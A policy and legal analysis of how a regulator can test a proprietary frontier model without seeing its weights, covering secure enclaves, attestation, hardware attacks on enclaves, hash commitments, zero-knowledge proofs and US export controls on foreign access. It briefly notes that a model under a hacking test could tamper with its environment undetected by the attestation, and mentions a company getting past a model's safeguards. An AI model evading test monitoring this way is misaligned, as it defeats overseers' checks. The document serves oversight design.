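### Protected chips

Confidential computing replaces some of the trust between developer and tester with trust in a chip. The chip sets up an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. As Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a test in an enclave works roughly like this:

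1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the result. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The developer and the tester each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. They also send the chip a fresh random number to include in the statement, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
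5. If everything matches, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the tester its encrypted questions. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

Both sides have to trust the chip manufacturer, which could vouch for a fake chip. They also have to trust the software, because the attestation shows which software is running but not what it does. Someone has to read the code, then rebuild it and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation. But developers want to hide parts of the code that runs their models, and hidden code could send the tester's questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages, while a program checks that these passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

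The party that sets up the enclave can also switch it off. If that party is Company A, it could end a test that was going badly. An authority should therefore either host the enclave itself or treat an unexplained shutdown as a refusal of access.

### The enclave trials

Anthropic and AISI made a first attempt in 2024, described by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions, so the test involved no real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code. The tester could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a proprietary model.

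Google went further in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the company's lighter commercial models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, encrypted them for the test, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore.

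The Singapore test is the closest precedent for a foreign government that wants to examine an American model without revealing its questions. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, acknowledge several gaps in the test. The engineers could not rewrite all of Google's code with open functions, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

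An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this trial, the cloud company was also the developer under examination, so Singapore still had to trust Google. It needed less trust than if it had used Google's ordinary interface, because Google would have had to tamper with its own system to read the questions. The AI Office could reduce this problem by running the test in the cloud of a company that doesn't own the model. The technical report gives no scores or running costs, so the trial provides little evidence of how well such a test finds dangerous behaviour.

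### Cost and speed

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports costs. It compares Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters running in an enclave on Amazon's cloud with the same model on an ordinary graphics chip, the type of processor that normally runs language models. The enclave used a general-purpose processor with too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed the weights to four bits per parameter.

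| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary graphics chip, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Correct answers in a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 48 times as expensive, mostly because of the slow processor. Encryption and the resources reserved for the enclave roughly doubled the price of using the same kind of processor without an enclave. If the AI Office asked this model its 400 questions about viruses and each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the test would cost about $23 instead of 48 cents. A regulator can afford that, but the test would take two and a half days instead of half an hour. Company A's model is also 125 times as large as the one tested.

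Newer graphics chips have their own protected mode, which removes most of this delay. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared speeds with and without this mode on the same machine with eight B200 chips. A model with 229 billion parameters ran only 1.5 to 3 per cent slower with protection, though bad settings could increase the slowdown to 30 or 40 per cent. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower, which a tester who wants to fine-tune the model should allow for. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, but they describe their method in detail, and the comparison is easy to repeat. They did not test whether the protection could be broken.

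In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought enclave tests needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they would work for frontier models. These measurements largely resolve that concern for a model that fits on one machine, but Company A's model may not fit. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so 2 terabytes of weights need at least eleven chips, and Asad and Grunseid tested a machine with eight. The company could make the model fit by storing each parameter in one byte, but it would then have to show that the smaller version behaves the same as the original. Otherwise, the enclave would have to span several machines with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

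Human work may cause longer delays than the chips. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues note that the 2024 method also required everyone to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient between Brussels and San Francisco because they are nine hours apart. Common standards would save each regulator from negotiating and checking everything again. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on such tests and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

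### Attacks on the chip

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that break the protection of enclaves on common server processors. In both, the attacker places a small device between the memory and its slot. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposed defence against such attacks, these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone who watches the encrypted traffic can recognise repetitions and work out secrets from them. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

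The attack can also reveal the secret key that signs attestations. A thief with that key could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave, and the developer would then send its weights to the thief. The researchers also used stolen keys to bypass the protection on NVIDIA's graphics chips.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures to this attack because its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. Research on enclaves often excludes physical attacks too, including *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for certifying properties of large models. A real fix requires new processors.

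Security therefore depends on who can touch the machine. An employee could attach the device and read the AI Office's questions if the machine is in Company A's data centre, while an official or a burglar could get the weights if it is in the AI Office. A guarded data centre that belongs to neither is safer, but the developer must also verify that the attestation comes from a machine in that building, since a thief could use a key taken from a similar machine elsewhere. *TEE Anchor* proposes that both the manufacturer and the organisation running the machine should vouch for it.

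Enclaves work well for question-and-answer tests, but a hacking test needs simulated networks and software tools, and every connection is another possible leak. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could also help with hacking tests, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the hash and trigger an immediate halt. This is doubtful because the attestation, as Asad and Grunseid describe it, covers the software loaded at the start. A model could exploit a flaw in running software without changing what the chip measured at launch.

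### Fixing which model was tested

The AI Office can use a hash to stop Company A from swapping models. Before the test, the company computes a hash of the complete weights file and gives it to the office. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the company cannot change the weights afterward without changing the hash. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing 2 terabytes takes about 17 minutes.

The office can also commit to its questions by giving Company A a hash of them before the test. If the company later complains that the office added harder questions after seeing the first answers, the office can reveal the questions to a court, which can check them against the hash.

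A commitment doesn't show that the computer loaded the right file. On site, officials can compute the hash themselves if they trust the machine. If the model runs in an enclave, the attestation can include the hash. Schnabl and colleagues' system signs a single statement containing the hashes of the model, the test code, the questions and the result, and publishes it in a permanent log. Customers can later ask for proof that the model answering them has the same hash, but only if that model also runs in an enclave. Such proof would have helped with the problem British officials had with Huawei's software.

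Without an enclave, regulators have to compare the public product's answers with those of the tested model. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers do not yet understand the limits of such fingerprinting well. A hash changes completely if the developer alters a single number, so it cannot distinguish a harmless correction from a new model. Company A would need a new commitment for every update, and the AI Office would have to decide which updates require a new test.

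### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets Company A convince the AI Office that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. The company first commits to its weights. The office sends its questions, and the company runs the model and returns the answers with a proof. The office then uses a program to check that the committed weights produce those answers. If the company had used another model or edited an answer, it could not produce a valid proof.

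The office doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, a cloud company or Company A's computers, because the protection is mathematical. But the developer runs the model and so has to see the questions, which makes the method less useful than an enclave for secret tests. It is better suited to published tests, or to confirming a result a developer has already reported.

The cost is the bigger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave. The best-known experiment with a large language model, *zkLLM* (2024) by Sun, Li and Zhang, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the size, a trillion parameters would take 77 times as long:

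15 minutes × 77 ≈ 19 hours for one answer

19 hours × 400 answers ≈ 320 days

This is a rough estimate. Company A could use many machines at once, and many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the work. Better methods will also reduce the computing required. For now, a regulator could reasonably ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random after the test. If Company A had falsified 10 per cent of its answers, the regulator would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of catching it with 20 random proofs, which would take some 16 days of computing.

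### A perfect proof of the wrong test

Neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the test was adequate. Company A could prove that its model gave no dangerous help on 400 questions that were too easy to reveal anything. It could also prove the result for a model with its filters on, when the AI Office wanted to know what a thief could do with the filters removed.

Testing a compressed model can mislead in a subtler way. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a developer prove that a compressed model comes from the full one, so that a test of the compressed model can stand in for a test of the full model. But their compressed model answered fewer general knowledge questions correctly than the full model did. If compression also makes a model worse at biology, even an honest test of the compressed model would understate the danger of the full one.

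The result may also reveal too little. In their system, the test code releases only an overall score, which keeps questions and weights secret but hides whether the model refused a dangerous request or tried and failed. AVERI avoided this in the Google trial by decrypting and reading the answers itself. The AI Office should insist on reading the answers too, and on choosing its own questions, settings and model version before anyone calculates a hash.

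To detect a stronger model that Company A hasn't mentioned, Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for how the company has used its computing power. This could rule out large secret models or set an upper bound on their size, but the techniques are still at the research stage.

### When a regulator could hold a copy

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

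| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

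A regulator's copy should be at least as secure as the developer's, since a thief will choose the weaker of the two. Even equal security leaves the weights less safe than before. If each location has a 2 per cent chance of a theft every year, and the two are independent, the chance that someone steals the model from at least one of them is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 4 per cent

Frontier weights are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so the AI Office would need at least security level 4. RAND thought in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The Commission has rooms for classified papers, but to test Company A's model it would also need a secure cluster of at least eleven of the most advanced chips, and staff to run it. The Commission has not said what level its planned test environments will reach.

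Before accepting a copy of the weights, a regulator should have outside specialists attack its system and show the developer the results. It should keep the weights on machines without an internet connection, require two people to be present whenever anyone opens them, and set a date for destroying them. A regulator that cannot meet these conditions should use on-site inspection or an enclave instead.

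A sealed copy would be less risky. The AI Office would store the weights in encrypted form, and Company A would keep the key and release it only to an enclave that both sides had checked. This would preserve the tested version in case a later incident casts doubt on it, and a thief who took the file from Brussels could not run it. Company A could refuse to release the key, so the office would need a third party, perhaps a court, to hold a spare key.

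## When the home government restricts disclosure

The US government could stop a test even if Company A and the AI Office agreed on every detail. In 2026 it restricted foreign access to American models through one binding order under export law and through requests that had no clear legal force but that developers had good reason to follow.

### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the US Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Sending any of these abroad, even by email, is an export, but most exports don't require a licence. An exporter needs one if BIS lists the item as controlled for that destination, restricts the recipient or the intended use, or has told the exporter to apply.

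US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Letting someone read a file can be enough, so a view-only review does not avoid export law. If Company A shows a Finnish virologist a controlled file in its San Francisco reading room, it has exported the file to Finland, even if she takes no notes. American citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign persons.

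Model weights fit these rules best. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule. BIS formally removed the weights from the list in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Company A could now probably send its weights to Brussels without a licence, unless BIS had written to it about that model. The regulations also exempt end-to-end encrypted files, so an encrypted copy might not count as an export until the company released the key.

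Whether a document needs an export licence depends partly on its contents. Information that a company has published for anyone to copy is outside the regulations, but a Model Report that the AI Office keeps secret does not count as published. Even so, most of the report, including the test scores, could probably be sent to Brussels without a licence. A transcript that contains a working attack is more likely to need one, because BIS controls some hacking tools and the technology behind them. Rozenshtein thinks a model's answers could arguably count as controlled technology too.

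Foreign testers often receive no weights or files and only send questions to a model on an American server. For years BIS did not consider such remote use an export. It reasoned that a company renting out computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS took this view of cloud services in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which exporters still rely on.

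In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill had not become law by mid-November. By then Commerce had already used this power, which the bill's supporters evidently thought BIS did not yet have.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that a named export needs a licence, without having to publish a rule or consult anyone first. The government had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

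Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that he also threatened criminal charges. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

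The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to an official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the government sent the letter after failing to persuade Anthropic to hold back the models. The official added that the models had to stay locked until US security agencies had strengthened their own defences. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

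Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

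Fear of foreign military intelligence could justify keeping Mythos from a Chinese company, but it is a weak reason for keeping it from British and European safety officials. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The order also treated remote use as an export, although BIS still had its earlier opinions to the contrary on its website.

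The procedure was also disputed. On 18 June members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global reported.

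The government's best argument was urgency. If strangers can use a model to find unknown security holes and write code to exploit them, they may do the damage before a public consultation ends. This argument supports a short pause better than a lasting ban.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the usual court review, so a challenger cannot win just by showing that an order was unreasonable. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to decide, because judges normally dismiss a challenge to a withdrawn order unless the government seems likely to repeat it.

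The order applied to foreign authorities as well as ordinary customers. The EU received its first offer of Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). AISI also counted as a foreign person under the order. But Lutnick restricted only the models, not reports about them, so Anthropic could probably still have sent its test results to the AI Office.

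### Exemptions and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, and for Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos but a French official at ENISA could not.

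Lutnick withdrew all the controls in a third letter on 30 June, 18 days after the first. Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic offered Mythos to more partners in coordination with the government, but ENISA had to wait until September. The two later letters also had legal force, but they only removed duties the first had created.

The Commerce Department can send another such letter at any time, so a foreign authority that plans a six-month study of an American model cannot be sure of finishing it. The authority should run its most important tests first and keep its own record of the results, as far as the terms of access allow.

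### A framework nobody outside can read

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. It told the security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order expressly creates no licensing or pre-approval requirement. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that a president can create such a requirement by executive order only if an existing law gives him the power.

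The White House completed the framework in August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The AI Office might therefore ask Company A for access without knowing that the company had already promised Washington it would wait.

Company A would also have to leave any classified benchmark score out of its Model Report. It could still report the results of its own hacking tests, as long as they did not reveal the classified questions or scores.

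Critics doubt that developers are free to refuse. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The events of June support this view. At the government's request, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Anthropic did not hold back its models when officials asked, and received an export order, which showed developers that refusing a later request could have consequences.

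### The request about AISI

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. As far as is publicly known, the White House did not issue an order, so the companies could have refused without breaking the law.

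A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with its partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so either the American testers had finished first or the policy had exceptions.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It is unclear whether AISI was able to test the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on 22 September.

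Even a request to wait can prevent testing before release. Suppose Company A finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 31 March. If US agencies use their full 30 days, AISI gets the model on launch day. The delay may also depend on a small office, the American testing centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on models, which foreign authorities could previously read without asking anyone.

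The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI could again test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a journalist asked how long this would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government has published the terms, and the announcement concerned only Britain.

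### Measures since October

In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It restricts data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It does not stop a European official from testing an American model. But WilmerHale points out that BIS now claims power over remote computing services, which it previously said were outside its regulations. The firm also doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. If the courts accept the rule, the government will find it easier to defend another order like the one of 12 June.

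The White House and leading AI companies have also agreed on a voluntary safety accord. In early December the companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones Reuters listed gives foreign authorities access to the auditors' findings. A foreign regulator could ask a company for the findings, but the company might reply that it needs the US government's agreement first.

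### Source-code reviews by foreign governments

A developer that sells to the US military may also have to report what it shows foreign governments. In 2017 it emerged that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian defence agency review the code of security software that the Pentagon used. Congress responded with section 1655 of the defence authorization act for 2019, which bars the Defense Department from using certain information technology unless the supplier discloses such reviews.

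The duty is broadest for non-commercial products that a supplier develops for the department. The supplier must report if it has let any foreign government review the code of these products. For other products the department uses, it must report reviews by governments on a list of countries that pose a cybersecurity risk. It must also report any obligation to allow a review as a condition of a deal with a foreign government.

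If Company A let the AI Office read the code of its ordinary commercial model, it would probably not have to report this. The EU seems unlikely to be listed as a cybersecurity threat, and the Commission demands access as a regulator, not as a customer. Company A probably would have to report it if the AI Office read the code of a special version built for the Pentagon. The section refers to code and does not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether inspecting only the weights would count.

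Section 1655 does not forbid the review, but the department can demand measures to reduce the risk, and a supplier may refuse a foreign regulator rather than lose a defence contract. The department proposed the contract clauses for these reports only in November 2024, more than six years after Congress passed the law. A developer should check which clauses its own contracts contain before it agrees to a foreign code review.

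### When Brussels orders access and Washington forbids it

Suppose the Commission orders Company A under Article 92 to let three European experts test its newest model without safeguards. The tests must start on 1 April, and the experts will work from Brussels. In February the company received an is-informed letter that requires a licence before any foreign person uses the model.

A US developer commits an export offence if it gives the Commission documentation that Washington has barred it from disclosing. US law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for withholding the documentation, but few executives would risk prison to save their company from a fine.

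Washington would argue that the model could help hostile intelligence services break into American computers, that each additional tester gives those services another person to steal a password from, and that no licence condition can undo a leak. The Commission would answer that Europeans bear the risk if the model is unsafe, and that a company cannot sell a product in Europe while its government stops European inspectors from examining it. In July its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The Commission could also point out that the United States threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies when China cited national security to limit American audit inspections.

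Washington's argument is strongest for weights and for versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers never get. It is weak for a product that anyone in Paris can already buy, since three more users would hardly add to the danger. The Commission has the better case for models on sale in Europe, but its case is less certain for unreleased models, because the AI Act may not cover them.

Company A should apply for a licence as soon as it learns of the Commission's plan. BIS normally has 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, so if the company applies on 5 March, it may not have an answer until 3 June. The 90-day period can also pause while the US government asks a foreign government for assurances about how it will use the item. The company would need to ask the Commission for at least two more months.

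The application would also reveal to American officials what the Commission is investigating, because Company A has to tell BIS who will use the model and for what purpose. The Commission could limit this disclosure by agreeing with the company on a general description, such as "biological safety testing", that omits its questions and the suspected infringement.

BIS can attach conditions to the licence, for example that only the three experts may use the model and that they must not pass on its answers. The Commission might be unable to accept the second condition. If it used the answers to fine Company A, the company would have a right to see them, and the advisers of another accused developer might too. The licence should therefore allow disclosure in legal proceedings, with dangerous passages blacked out.

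A general exemption for trusted authorities would be faster than a new licence for every test. Lutnick's letter of 26 June set a precedent by exempting a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Commerce could add the AI Office and AISI to a similar list if they met agreed security standards. But it could also remove them, as Britain's experience in the autumn suggests.

Company A could redact only what the American order covers and send the Commission the rest, such as its test methods and scores. An is-informed letter that covered a passage could meet the Code of Practice's condition for redacting that passage from a Model Report.

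This exception applies to Model Reports and does not release the company from an order under Article 92. Redaction also works poorly for a model. If a developer removes the model's hacking abilities for the test, the experts are no longer testing the model they are investigating. For documents, the Commission could ask Company A for a letter from the Commerce Department that confirms the legal restriction exists and identifies it without revealing the secret.

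**Reviewers in the United States.** Flying the three experts to San Francisco would not help, because using the model there could be a deemed export. The Commission could instead appoint American citizens or permanent residents, such as a German biologist with a green card, provided they met its requirements for independence and secrecy.

However, foreign governments and international organisations also count as foreign persons under US export law. If the biologist tests the model on the Commission's behalf and sends it the complete answers, BIS could treat this as a release to the Commission. Company A should get BIS's written opinion first. A report with only scores and conclusions would be less likely to need a licence, and the experts could keep the full transcripts under seal in the United States. The Commission would then have to rely on people whom American officials could question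 or pressure.

If BIS denies the licence, Company A can refuse access and contest any fine by arguing that it had no lawful choice. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related argument in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), the *Wood Pulp* case. American exporters had agreed on prices, which US law permitted but did not require. The court found no conflict between US and EU law because the companies could have obeyed both. By the same reasoning, a request from Washington would not excuse Company A. A binding order backed by prison sentences would give it a much stronger defence, but the ruling does not settle whether that defence would succeed.

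American courts have faced the reverse situation, in which a foreign law forbids disclosure that an American court wants to order. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosure did not take away an American court's power to order it. The Commission could cite this ruling to argue that a foreign ban does not cancel its own demand. But in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Court ruled that a judge should not dismiss a company's case for failing to produce documents when Swiss law prevented it from producing them and it had tried in good faith to comply.

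The Commission could reasonably take the same approach to the fine. A company that applied for a licence in time, appealed against the refusal and handed over everything else deserves a small fine or none, while one that welcomed the American order as an excuse deserves a larger fine. Company A should therefore keep its correspondence with BIS, although it may need permission to show some of it to the Commission.

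After fining Company A, the Commission would still not know whether the model is safe. If it had evidence of a serious risk and no way to test the model, it could restrict the model's sale in Europe. That could cost Company A more than the fine, and it would give Washington a commercial reason to reconsider the licence.
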